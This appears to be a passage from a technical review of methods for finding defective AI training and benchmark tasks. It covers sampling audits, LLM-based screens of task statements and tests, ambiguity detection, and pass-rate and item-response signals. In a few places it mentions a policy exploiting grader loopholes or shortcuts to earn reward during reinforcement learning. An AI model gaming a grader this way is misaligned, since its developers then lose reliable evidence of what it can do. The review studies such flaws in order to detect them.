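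*X-Coder* (2026) audited 150 synthetic programming tasks. The reviewers considered 10% of the statements poorly defined and 12.7% of the reference solutions wrong. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to do online research, had people inspect 100 open-ended tasks that had already passed automatic filters. Two were underspecified and four had faulty scoring rubrics. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) checked 50 training problems and found one that nobody could answer from the information given. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, checked 20 of its environments. Six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. For example, one grader required particular spacing that the instructions did not mention.

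The first four audits below cover training data. The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples and low rates.

| Audit | Tasks read | Defect | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | 600 | Any error | 62% | 58–66% |
| *X-Coder* | 150 | Wrong reference solution | 12.7% | 8–19% |
| *QUEST* | 100 | Underspecified statement | 2% | 0.6–7% |
| *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* | 50 | Unanswerable | 2% | 0.4–10% |
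| *ProbeAgent* | 20 | Wrong or ambiguous | 30% | 15–52% |

The rates cannot be compared because each group looked for different defects. The intervals do not account for defects that the reviewers missed. The two audits that found 2% are also consistent with a true rate several times higher.

Klie and colleagues found few published error rates for datasets, and none came with an interval. *ANCHOR* (2026) does give an interval for its check of an automatic grader, which agreed with people on 87% of 100 randomly chosen attempts (79.0% to 92.2%).

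Very small samples can be misleading. Zhu and Kang also examined a set of mathematics answers that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong. Eight of the first 20 answers they sampled (40%) were correct, but their full checking procedure later removed only 16.4% of the set. If 16.4% were the true share of correct answers, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time. The sample may have been unusual, or the full procedure may have missed many correct answers.

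A larger sample does not help if reviewers choose what to read. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students reviewed mathematics problems for a training set and reported specific defects in 3.6% of their reviews. From pools of about 1,000 problems each, they picked ones they felt familiar enough to judge. They may have been less likely to pick obscure or badly worded problems, so the 3.6% figure cannot be extended to the whole set. The same objection applies to samples of tasks that an automatic check has flagged.

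When a defect is common and only its rate matters, reading a random sample can replace reading every task. Two annotators worked through most of SWE-Gym for Wang, Xu and He and found mismatches in 44.3% of the tasks they labelled. A random sample of 300 tasks would have put the rate within about five points of that figure for roughly an eighth of the work. However, the researchers also needed the label for each of those tasks to test their automatic checker.

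### What to do with a rejected batch

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. For a large task set, this would mean the full human review that sampling was meant to avoid. A lab can instead return the batch to the vendor, drop the source that failed, or look for a common cause and fix it.

The *X-Coder* audit shows how well the last option can work. Of the wrong test labels in its sample, 94% had the same cause: some tasks asked for a function but did not specify a standard input and output format, and the pipeline gave their tests empty expected outputs. A program can recognise this pattern, so although reviewers had read only 150 tasks, the developers filtered every such task out of the full dataset before building the final training set. After such a repair, reviewers need a fresh random sample because the old one no longer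 represents the dataset.

When defects have separate causes, a sampling audit leaves most of them in place. If 3% of 32,000 tasks are bad, a random sample of 300 will contain about nine of the 960 bad tasks. That gives the lab good reason to reject the batch, or to accept it if 3% is tolerable, but deleting those nine leaves about 951 bad tasks unidentified. Finding them requires running a check on every task.

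## Automated screening of task statements and tests

An automated screen reads every task and flags those that look defective. Requirements engineers built similar tools, mainly to save inspectors' time, long before language models could do the reading.

### Word lists

In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016) use "requirements smell" to mean wording that often signals a defect. An example is requiring a sensor to work with "sufficient accuracy", which nobody can test without knowing how much is sufficient. Their tool uses dictionaries and simple grammatical analysis to find eight kinds of smell, including superlatives, vague pronouns and loopholes such as "as far as possible". On documents from three companies and a university course, its precision (the share of flags that were right) averaged 59% and its recall (the share of smells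 it found, also called sensitivity) averaged 82%, though both varied a lot.

*Detecting Terminological Ambiguity in User Stories* (Dalpiaz, van der Schalk and colleagues, 2019) compared reading on paper with using a tool that highlighted pairs of terms likely to be ambiguous. In half-hour sessions, 28 small groups of students looked for pairs, such as "gallery" and "media gallery", that might or might not mean the same thing. They found significantly more of the ambiguous pairs on paper, and precision did not differ significantly. However, the students had practised more on paper, and Dalpiaz and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

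Word lists are poorly suited to finding the defects in training tasks. The pylint task is defective because its statement leaves out the name `get_annotation`, and a word list cannot flag a missing word. Most of the ambiguities Kamsties studied also depended on technical context, which a word list cannot take into account.

### SPICE: one rubric, three judgments

Language models can look for missing information. Oliva and colleagues gave up on manual labelling and built SPICE, a tool that has a model rate each task on OpenAI's four-point scales.

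To rate a task statement, SPICE strips the formatting from the bug report and adds a checklist of common problems, such as missing context or no way to reproduce the bug. The checklist comes from the reasons OpenAI's annotators wrote for 20 tasks on which all three agreed. To rate the tests, SPICE uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that makes a compact map of the repository, and directs it to the files the reference solution and the tests change. If the model gives the tests anything but the best rating, it has to supply a counterexample, such as a valid patch that the tests would reject.

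SPICE makes each judgment three times and takes the majority, or the median if there is no majority. If each run were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But the three runs share a model and a prompt, so they can all make the same mistake.

Screening 1,000 tasks costs about $5.10, of which $4.99 goes on the tests. At that price, 32,000 tasks would cost $163.

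Oliva and colleagues report an accuracy of 67% at identifying the tasks that OpenAI's annotators had labelled unsolvable. On 110 SWE-bench tasks, the best models matched the majority of the annotators on 87.3% of the statements and 68.5% of the tests. Because the annotators had agreed so poorly with one another, they also asked people to review SPICE's labels and reasons for 48 tasks. The reviewers accepted 93.5% of the labels for statements but only 60% of those for tests, often because SPICE was too harsh on simple, valid tests. Reading SPICE's reasons first may have made the reviewers more likely to agree.

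Disagreement between the three runs was a useful sign that a label might be wrong. For the tests, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.45 when reviewers accepted the label and −0.06 when they rejected it. A lab could therefore accept the labels on which the runs agree and have people check the rest.

### SWE-rebench V2: judges from different developers

Badertdinov and colleagues used three models from different developers, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge their task statements. They compared several prompts on the 1,699 tasks that OpenAI's annotators had labelled, and counted a statement as underspecified if any of the three annotators had rated it 2 or 3.

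| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rubric | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| The rubric with extra advice written by GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| SPICE's prompt | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| The rubric, with the reference solution and tests shown | 0.83 | 0.10 |

They chose the last prompt because they cared most about precision. About 650 of the 1,699 statements were underspecified, so a recall of 0.10 means the prompt caught about 65 of them. A precision of 0.83 means it also flagged about 13 statements that were not underspecified. Removing all 78 flagged statements would reduce the underspecified share only from 38% to 36%.

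Removing a task only when all three judges object raises precision and lowers recall, while removing it on a single objection does the opposite. In the published comparison, consensus among the three models had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.06, which fits the rule that all three must object. But Badertdinov and colleagues write that their pipeline kept a task only if all three judges approved it, so a single objection would have removed it. The filter removed 20% of the tasks, cutting the set from 41,349 to 33,049, while the chosen prompt had flagged only about 5% of the SWE-bench tasks. The mined statements may have been worse than SWE-bench's, but the measured precision may also not apply to the filter that ran.

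A model in the pipeline also tags each task with suspected faults, such as tests that expect a name missing from the task statement, and lists the functions and classes that the tests use. Adding that list to the task statement would repair a task like the one from pylint, so the developers could keep it.

### EXLABEL: lessons from past labels

A general rubric leaves the judge to decide what counts as a reasonable requirement. EXLABEL, which *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) introduces, builds a bank of written lessons from tasks that people have already labelled. For each labelled task, a language model does the following:

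1. It summarises the type of problem, the problem itself and what the tests check.
2. It searches the bank for lessons from similar tasks, using both shared words and similarity of meaning, and picks the three most useful.
3. It predicts the label and gives its reasons.
4. It compares its answer with the human label and writes a lesson about what worked and what went wrong.
5. It adds the lesson to the bank, and edits or deletes older lessons that conflict with it.

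For each new task, EXLABEL repeats the first three steps. One of its lessons, from a task in xarray (a Python library for labelled arrays), is that tests should allow different wordings of an error message when the exact text isn't essential.

The lessons matter most for judging tests. The published scores imply that EXLABEL, using GPT-5.6 Luna, caught 52 of the 56 Python tasks with inadequate tests and wrongly flagged 23 of the 109 others. Without the lessons, the same model caught only 4 of the 56. It could probably analyze the tests equally well in both cases, but without the lessons it lacked the information that OpenAI's annotators counted it as a defect when a test required an error message the task statement didn't give.

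### Why most flags can be wrong

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also compares EXLABEL with SPICE and several simpler methods. The comparison is independent of SPICE's developers, but it comes from the team behind a competing tool. The Python test of clarity contains 300 tasks, of which 18 are underspecified. The counts below are calculated from the false-positive rates and F1 scores that the paper reports. All the methods here ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

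| Method | Underspecified tasks caught (of 18) | Sound tasks flagged (of 282) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 18 | 81 | 18% |
| A single simple prompt | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Claude Code, exploring the repository | 10 | 14 | 42% |
| Codex, exploring the repository | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| EXLABEL | 11 | 7 | 61% |

SPICE's false-positive rate was 28.7%, which is about 81 of the 282 sound tasks. Its F1 score was 30.8%, where

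F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false flags + missed)

With 81 false flags, only 18 caught and none missed gives that score, since 36/117 is 30.8%.

SPICE therefore found every underspecified task, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong. Sound tasks outnumber underspecified ones by almost 16 to 1 in this test, so even a moderate false-positive rate produces more false flags than there are defects. Accuracy is a misleading measure here because a tool that flagged nothing would be right on 282 of the 300 tasks (94%), while SPICE was right on 73%.

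If a share π of tasks is defective, the precision of a screen is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

SPICE's precision is 18% in this test, where 6% of tasks are underspecified. If 38% were underspecified, as in SWE-bench under OpenAI's strict rule, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 68%. EXLABEL's precision would rise from 61% to 94%. A lab therefore needs to estimate the defect rate in its own set, for example with a sampling audit, before it can interpret a screen's flags.

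The better choice also depends on what the tasks cost. SPICE caught seven more underspecified tasks than EXLABEL but also flagged 74 more tasks that were sound. A group with 800,000 mined tasks might accept that loss, but a lab that had paid a vendor $1,000 per task would be discarding an extra $74,000 worth of good tasks to remove seven more bad ones.

The figures for EXLABEL are rough because the test has so few underspecified tasks. It caught 11 of 18, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from 39% to 80%. The benchmark also keeps only tasks on which all the annotators agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases and helps explain why just 6% are underspecified. EXLABEL's lessons came from labels in the same collection, so it may have learned the annotators' conventions.

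Changing the model can affect a screen's accuracy as much as changing the tool. With Qwen3.8-27B, SPICE caught 14 of the 18 underspecified tasks (78%) and wrongly flagged only 21 others. In the test by Badertdinov and colleagues, which used a different model and a stricter rule for combining the human labels, SPICE's prompt had a recall of 34%. Developers who change the model behind a screen need to measure the screen's error rates again.

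EXLABEL's advantage over SPICE nearly disappears for Python tests, where SPICE caught 50 of the 56 inadequate suites and wrongly flagged 26 others. Both tools performed poorly at judging whether task statements were clear for other programming languages, where EXLABEL with GPT-5.6 Luna caught 9 of 26 underspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 32 others.

### Comparing several interpretations

Kamsties and colleagues thought that comparing several people's interpretations was practical only for small sets of requirements. Comparing interpretations takes much less work with language models, because a model can turn a statement into many programs and a computer can compare what the programs do.

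Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, describe the usual procedure. A model writes a number of programs, say 20, from the same statement. It also generates test inputs, and programs that return the same outputs on all of them go into one cluster. An earlier system, ClarifyGPT, treats a statement as ambiguous if there is more than one cluster. A measure called semantic entropy shows how widely the programs are spread:

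SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of programs in a cluster, and the sum runs over all the clusters. In one task, the program must "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Of the programs written by the model DeepSeek-V3, 10% swapped the case of every letter before replacing the vowels, as the statement's author intended, and the other 90% swapped the case of the consonants only. The entropy is −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or about 0.33. If all the programs behaved the same way, it would be zero.

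This indirect method is attractive because models have often done badly when asked outright. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested whether models could tell clear requirements from ambiguous versions of them. Their precision in flagging ambiguous requirements was about 50%, because they also flagged many clear ones. Flagging everything would give the same precision if the two kinds were equally common. Some of the models tested are now old, such as Claude 3.5.

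The interpretations can also be logical formulas or process models. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a model translate each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, then used a solver to check whether the translations were equivalent. They differed for 12 requirements. One recurring cause was overlapping ranges. For example, if one rule covers flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covers "200 to 400 mL/min", it is unclear which applies at exactly 200. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) generated several models of a business process from the same description and simulated them to see whether they behaved differently.

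All these methods miss an ambiguity if the model chooses the same interpretation every time. In another of Jia and colleagues' examples, the task is to remove "repeating" connections from a graph. This could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection, or all but the first. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, although an example in the statement showed that the author wanted every copy removed. The entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have passed the statement as clear. The engineers who all assumed the minimum water level made the same kind of mistake.

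Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how common this is. Their procedure draws one program at a time and stops when one behaves differently from the first. If none does, the statement counts as collapsed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on statements that had been deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. With ten programs per statement, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks produced programs that all behaved the same on the test inputs.

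Ten matching programs are also weak evidence that the model has no other interpretation. If another interpretation appears in a share ε of programs, the chance of missing it in all ten is (1 − ε)^10. This is 5% when ε is about 0.26, so ten matching programs rule out, with 95% confidence, only interpretations that the model adopts more than about 26% of the time. Lowering that threshold to 10% would take 29 matching programs.

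Collapse does little harm when the models share the intended interpretation. But Richter and Papadakis found that models consistently chose a wrong interpretation in more than 10% of the original MBPP tasks, and in over 50% of some underspecified versions. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The models returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

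If the statement contains an example, running the programs on it can expose a misreading they all share. In the "repeating" case, all 20 programs failed the example. Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, uses such failures to rewrite the statement, and here the repaired statement specified keeping only connections that appear exactly once. Across two benchmarks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the statements and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points.

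Having a model answer in more than one formal language can also reveal ambiguity in a task statement. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a model write specifications in two formal languages. One task asked whether any rotation of a second word appears inside a first word, without saying what to do if the second word is empty. For that case, specifications in one language mostly required the answer "true" and those in the other mostly required "false". Sampling in either language alone would have suggested that the statement was clear. This single example does not show how often a second language would help.

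Another option is to tell the model to look for alternatives, as Zhang and colleagues did when they checked SWE-Gym. Their method also works on whole repositories, while most of the other studies used short, self-contained functions, which are much easier to run and compare.

### Tests that demand too much

A wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. Over-strict tests are harder to detect by running code, because a patch that fails may be wrong. Someone has to decide whether the task statement allows the patch.

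Aggarwal and Hu use two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to make that decision. Each model reads only the task statement and the tests, lists everything the tests require, and marks each requirement as settled by the statement, settled by convention, or open. For each open requirement, it tries to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would fail the tests. It then scores the task from 1 to 4, and the screen flags the task only if both models give it a 3 or 4.

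One flagged task comes from a Django bug report about a date-selection widget that crashed when a request contained a very large year. The test requires the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the bug report. A developer who instead returned the submitted values, as the widget already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The pair had a recall of 89% and a false-positive rate of 4%, but using two judges made little difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 alone had the same rates on the test set. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% of the defects but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Running the same prompt again changed the verdict on 6 of 138 tasks. Recall was 97% on tasks from SWE-bench but 78% on those from SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer statements specify more of the details that the tests check.

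Because the models cannot see the repository, they may flag a requirement as unclear when the project's conventions would settle it. Agents that explore the repository, like the investigator agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, could look for those conventions but would cost more to run.

An automated auditor may flag a defective task for the wrong reason, so counting every such flag as a detection can overstate recall. Aggarwal and Hu cite *Task Verification Bench*, which tests auditors on defects that benchmark maintainers have acknowledged. There, this way of counting overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. Whether the auditor found the actual defect matters to anyone who wants to repair a task instead of discarding it.

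Repairs can introduce defects too. When Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, its new version of one pylint test accepted any absolute path containing "pylint", including wrong ones. In training, such a repair could do more harm than the overly strict test it replaced.

### How far screens disagree

PAIChecker, a tool by Wang, Xu and He, also reads the discussions around the original bug report and code change. One agent checks whether the reporter later added or changed information. Another compares the bug report with the stated purpose of the code change, and a third searches for other changes that addressed the same bug. A coordinator drops any label that the evidence does not support and can add a label for mismatches outside the usual categories. A final agent reads the code and can only remove labels. In one case, the description of a change to the Python type checker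 mypy listed four bugs as fixed, which looked like a mismatch with a single bug report. The final agent found that all four reports described the same fault and removed the label.

PAIChecker matched the human labels on 92.12% of the 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro and on 80.6% with Qwen 3.5 Plus. With Qwen, it missed more than a third of the mismatches. The check by Zhang and colleagues showed that the human labels were incomplete. Wang, Xu and He also ran PAIChecker on 200 open code changes and reported 78 possible mismatches to the projects' developers, who responded to 17 of the reports and confirmed 16 of those. Screening costs between $0.08 and $0.23 per task, at least 15 times as much as SPICE. The method cannot work on synthetic tasks because they have no such discussions.

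Wang, Xu and He compared the two tools on 644 tasks that both had screened. SPICE flagged 143, PAIChecker flagged 281, and both flagged 78. Random flagging at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 62 (143 × 281 / 644). The difference is too large to be luck, but the agreement is weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.10. SPICE flagged only 22% of these tasks, although it had rejected 68% of the 6,802 SWE-Gym tasks in its own release. The 644 tasks may be unusual, or Wang, Xu and He may have counted SPICE's flags more narrowly.

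Part of the disagreement comes from what the tools check. PAIChecker flagged a task from dask, a Python library for parallel computing, because the reference solution had introduced a new bug. SPICE, which has no rating for that problem, did not flag it. Only SPICE flagged another dask task, because of a difference in a function's name that Wang, Xu and He considered harmless.

With two overlapping sets of flags, it is tempting to estimate the total number of defects by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose they catch and mark n₁ fish in a lake, release them, and later catch n₂ fish, of which m have marks. The marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be about the same as the marked share of the whole population, n₁/N. Rearranging gives

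N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

For the two screens, this is 143 × 281 / 78, or about 515 defective tasks out of 644. That would be 80%, compared with the 44% that the human annotators found across all of SWE-Gym.

The estimate is unreliable because the method assumes that both tools look for the same defects and flag only defective tasks. When the tools look for different defects, their flags overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. False flags also raise it. Suppose 100 of the 644 tasks are defective and each tool independently catches 80 of them. The tools would share about 64 catches, giving the correct estimate of 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Now suppose each tool also flags 60 sound tasks at random. Each then has 140 flags, they share about 71, and the estimate rises to 276. Two tools that flagged tasks at random would produce an estimate of about 644, however many defects there were.

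If both tools find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones, their findings overlap heavily and the estimate is too low rather than too high.

### A defect that five judges missed

The task django-15869 in the EXLABEL comparison shows how several judges can fail together. Its statement asks the developer to deprecate `length_is`, a filter used in Django's page templates, in favour of another filter, `length`. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with exact wording that the statement does not give. The human annotators judged the test inadequate because a developer who wrote a good warning in other words would fail.

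*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compares EXLABEL with five other methods, all of which rated this example adequate. The simple prompt's output listed the match between the test and the warning in the reference solution as a good sign, although that match was the source of the problem. A version that retrieves similar labelled tasks found one about web addresses, which did not help. SPICE found the relevant files but still classed the tests as covering all reasonable solutions.

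Codex and Claude Code searched the repository, found other deprecation tests that checked exact messages, and inferred that the wording was part of the intended behaviour. But those tests show only how Django's developers write tests, and would not help anyone guess the wording of a new message. EXLABEL got the answer right because it retrieved a lesson warning against tests that reject reasonable alternatives.

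All five methods passed the task, so a majority vote would have passed it too. Their agreement is weak evidence that the task is sound, because they ran on the same underlying models and treated consistency with the reference solution or the project as a sign of quality. A lab that combines such methods needs to check how often they make the same mistakes, using tasks whose defects it already knows.

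### Training on screened tasks

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* also tested whether screening tasks improves the model trained on them. The researchers drew 5,000 random tasks from the first version of SWE-rebench and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt them. Each screen, using GPT-5.6 Luna, then removed the tasks it flagged as underspecified or badly tested. The researchers fine-tuned a base model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the successful attempts at the remaining tasks and measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved.

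| Screen | Tasks removed | Successful attempts used | Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| A single simple prompt | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| SPICE | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| EXLABEL | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

The model trained on EXLABEL's selection did best, although it was trained on less than half as many attempts as the unfiltered set supplied. It solved 43 more of the 500 test tasks than the SPICE version, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test tasks. The SPICE version solved only 16 more than the model trained without screening, which could be due to chance. The simple prompt removed 43% of the tasks, and the resulting model did slightly worse than the one trained without screening.

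EXLABEL may have had an advantage in this test. Its lessons came partly from human labels on SWE-bench, and OpenAI had used the same labels to choose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The filter may therefore have favoured training tasks that resembled those in the test. It may also have favoured easier tasks, since the number of successful attempts per remaining task rose from 0.46 to 0.63.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate successful attempts and never shows it failed ones. When over-strict tests reject a good solution, fine-tuning only loses an example, but reinforcement learning gives that solution a negative advantage if other rollouts in its group pass. Low-coverage tests put some wrong solutions into the fine-tuning data, but the model can't discover new shortcuts and earn reward for them, as it could in reinforcement learning. Screening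 could therefore matter more in reinforcement learning. Badertdinov and colleagues, whose dataset is meant for reinforcement learning, left comparing training with and without filtering to future work.

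## Pass rates as evidence of a broken task

Once a policy starts attempting tasks, its results provide another kind of evidence about the tasks. The training system already records every reward, so a developer can look for odd results across 32,000 tasks without reading any of them. Each odd pattern can come from a defect in the task or from a harmless cause.

| Pattern | Possible defect | Innocent explanation | Next step |
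|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | Impossible task or over-strict tests | Hard task, or too few attempts | Have a person solve it blind |
| Always solved | Leaked answer, or a grader that accepts almost anything | Easy task | Submit a deliberately incomplete answer |
| Weak models pass and strong ones fail | Wrong reference answer, or a grader that penalises good answers | Strong models share a plausible mistake | Compare the strong models' answers with the reference |
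| Sudden jump during training | The policy found a loophole | The policy learned a skill that the task needs | Read the first successful rollouts |
| Results unlike those of tasks from the same template | Bad data in one task | Unusually hard or easy values | Compare the inputs |

A task that the policy always solves no longer changes the policy. But if a loophole brought the pass rate to 100%, the policy was learning to exploit that loophole while the rate rose.

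### When a task is never solved

A pass rate of zero often indicates a defective task. Zhang and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym. It never solved 77 of them, and 57 of those (74%) had tests that rejected correct fixes. Among the tasks it solved sometimes but not always, 20% had such tests. Language models judged the tests without seeing the pass rates. Human labels from the *PAIChecker* study gave a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

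Results from repaired task statements support the same conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirements, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. The average did not change on unrepaired tasks that they measured again. After they added one sentence to a task from moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the model's successes on it rose from zero to seven.

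*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the same pattern in another mined collection, where tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be low quality.

Some never-solved tasks are sound, so discarding them all would lose useful training material. During training, the policy earned reward on 7.6% of its attempts at the never-solved tasks that passed the audit by Zhang and colleagues, compared with 0.8% of its attempts at the flawed ones.

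### How many failures are enough

If a task has a true pass rate of p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for a clean sample. For a pass rate of 2%, that chance is 85% with eight attempts, 27% with 64 and 7.5% with 128. Bringing it below 5% takes 149 attempts.

Suppose a set of 1,000 tasks contains 100 impossible tasks, 200 that the policy solves 2% of the time, and 700 easy ones. The table shows how well zero successes would identify the impossible tasks.

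| Attempts per task | Impossible tasks with no success | Hard but sound tasks with no success | Share of unsolved tasks that are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 170 | 37% |
| 64 | 100 | 55 | 65% |
| 128 | 100 | 15 | 87% |

The extra attempts are only necessary for tasks that are still at zero. After the first eight attempts, that leaves 270 of the 1,000.

Practitioners gave Barber and Denain thresholds in this range, either a pass rate of 2 or 3% or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with a true pass rate of 2% would fail the one-in-64 rule more than a quarter of the time, so these rules are not equivalent. One interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% become learnable after some training. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

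A founder warned that a task with a pass rate of zero might be impossible unless another annotator had solved it blind. In a blind solve, a person works from the task statement and the environment, without seeing the reference solution or the hidden tests, and submits an answer to the same grader. If the answer passes, the task is possible and at least one reader could work out what it required.

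A failed blind solve is harder to interpret because the person may have made a mistake, but the failing test often shows the cause. Someone attempting the pylint task from earlier would probably write a working function under a different name, fail, and then see that the test imports `get_annotation`. A successful blind solve doesn't rule out a loophole, since it tests only whether the grader accepts good work.

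A stronger model can identify tasks that may be broken with fewer resources. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection discarded tasks that a strong model could not solve within a set number of attempts. Reflection acknowledged that repeated failure does not prove a task is impossible, but used the rule because it was practical.

### Sudden jumps

A single task's learning curve is usually too noisy to show a jump clearly. Zhang and colleagues trained for 80 steps, during which each task came up two or three times, with eight rollouts each time. A task whose true pass rate stays at 50% has about a 4% chance of gaining four or more successes from one group of eight to the next. Among 32,000 such tasks, more than 1,200 would appear to jump by luck.

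Combining the results of all tasks from one template or source gives a much smoother pass-rate curve than a single task does. If pass rates on 100 tasks from the same template rise together while those on the rest of the set barely change, chance is not a plausible explanation. The policy may still have learned something legitimate, such as how to use a tool that all 100 tasks require.

Rising agreement among rollouts can also expose a wrong reference answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tracked the most common answer to each mathematics problem during training. They used it in place of the reference answer if its share kept rising and it had been the most common answer over earlier passes. In one test, they first replaced half the reference answers with text the model was unlikely to produce, and their correction raised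 the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9.

The method relies on the policy converging on correct answers, but models sometimes all settle on the same misreading. A cautious developer could use the signal to choose which reference answers to check, without replacing any automatically. The method is also harder to apply to coding tasks, because two correct patches rarely look the same.

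### Tasks from the same template

Templates make pass rates easier to interpret because a developer can compare each task with others from the same template. For example, the ambiguity in the earlier template that asks for orders "since" a date affects 300 of its 1,000 tasks. If the policy would solve 80% of attempts with clear wording, but leaves out orders placed on the date itself half the time, it will pass 80% of its attempts at the 700 unaffected tasks and 40% at the 300 affected ones.

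With eight rollouts per task, flagging every task with three or fewer passes would catch about 178 of the 300 ambiguous tasks and only about seven of the others. The developer would then need to read a few of them to notice what the flagged tasks have in common.

This comparison fails if the whole template is defective. If every grader accepts the same trick, all the siblings will have similar pass rates, so none will stand out.

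### Item-response methods

Exam designers have dealt with similar problems for decades. A question with a wrong answer key tends to produce odd results, so statistics can pick it out for review. The data are a grid with one row per test-taker and one column per question, or item, and each cell records a pass or a fail. For AI benchmarks, the test-takers are models.

Item response theory describes each item by how the chance of passing changes with ability. In a common version,

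P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger passes 73% of the time and a model one unit weaker passes 27%. If a is 3, those figures become 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models more sharply. If a is negative, stronger models do worse on the item than weaker ones.

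A simpler measure is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between models' results on one item and their total scores. Suppose four models score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-item test. An item that only the two best models pass has a correlation of +0.89, while one that only the two worst pass has a correlation of −0.89.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a negative correlation is suspicious. If every item depends on the same underlying ability, the chance of passing each one rises with that ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability cannot have a negative covariance, so any two items should have a correlation of zero or more, and each item should have a positive correlation with the total score. A negative correlation means that the assumption fails in some way for that item.

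The grader is often at fault. One grade-school problem asks for the total cost in dollars of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that wrote prices the way the question did lost the point. In a safety benchmark, a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

Success on an item can also correlate negatively with overall score when the item isn't broken. If a benchmark tests several distinct skills, a model that is strong overall may be weak at the one the item requires.

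### How well the flags held up

Truong and colleagues applied these ideas to nine benchmarks, using published results from 40 to 91 models on each. They scored each item by its average correlation with all the others and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each benchmark. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker and an author of one of the benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%). The rates were lower on the other eight.

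Reading questions at random would also have found flaws, so 84% overstates how much the statistics helped. People who inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, judged about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the grader.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used results from 114 models on 20,986 items. Their version of the formula adds a floor c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, the pass rate that an arbitrarily strong model would reach:

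P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and checked which version explained the results better. If d is 0, the chance of matching the answer key falls towards zero as models get stronger. A language model judged that 95% of the 200 items that best fitted this pattern had wrong labels. It weighed the opinions of several strong models to decide, so a mistake that strong models share could count as an error in the key.

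Most of the signal came from strong models disagreeing with the answer key. Ranking tasks only by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key gave a precision of 91.5% for the top 200.

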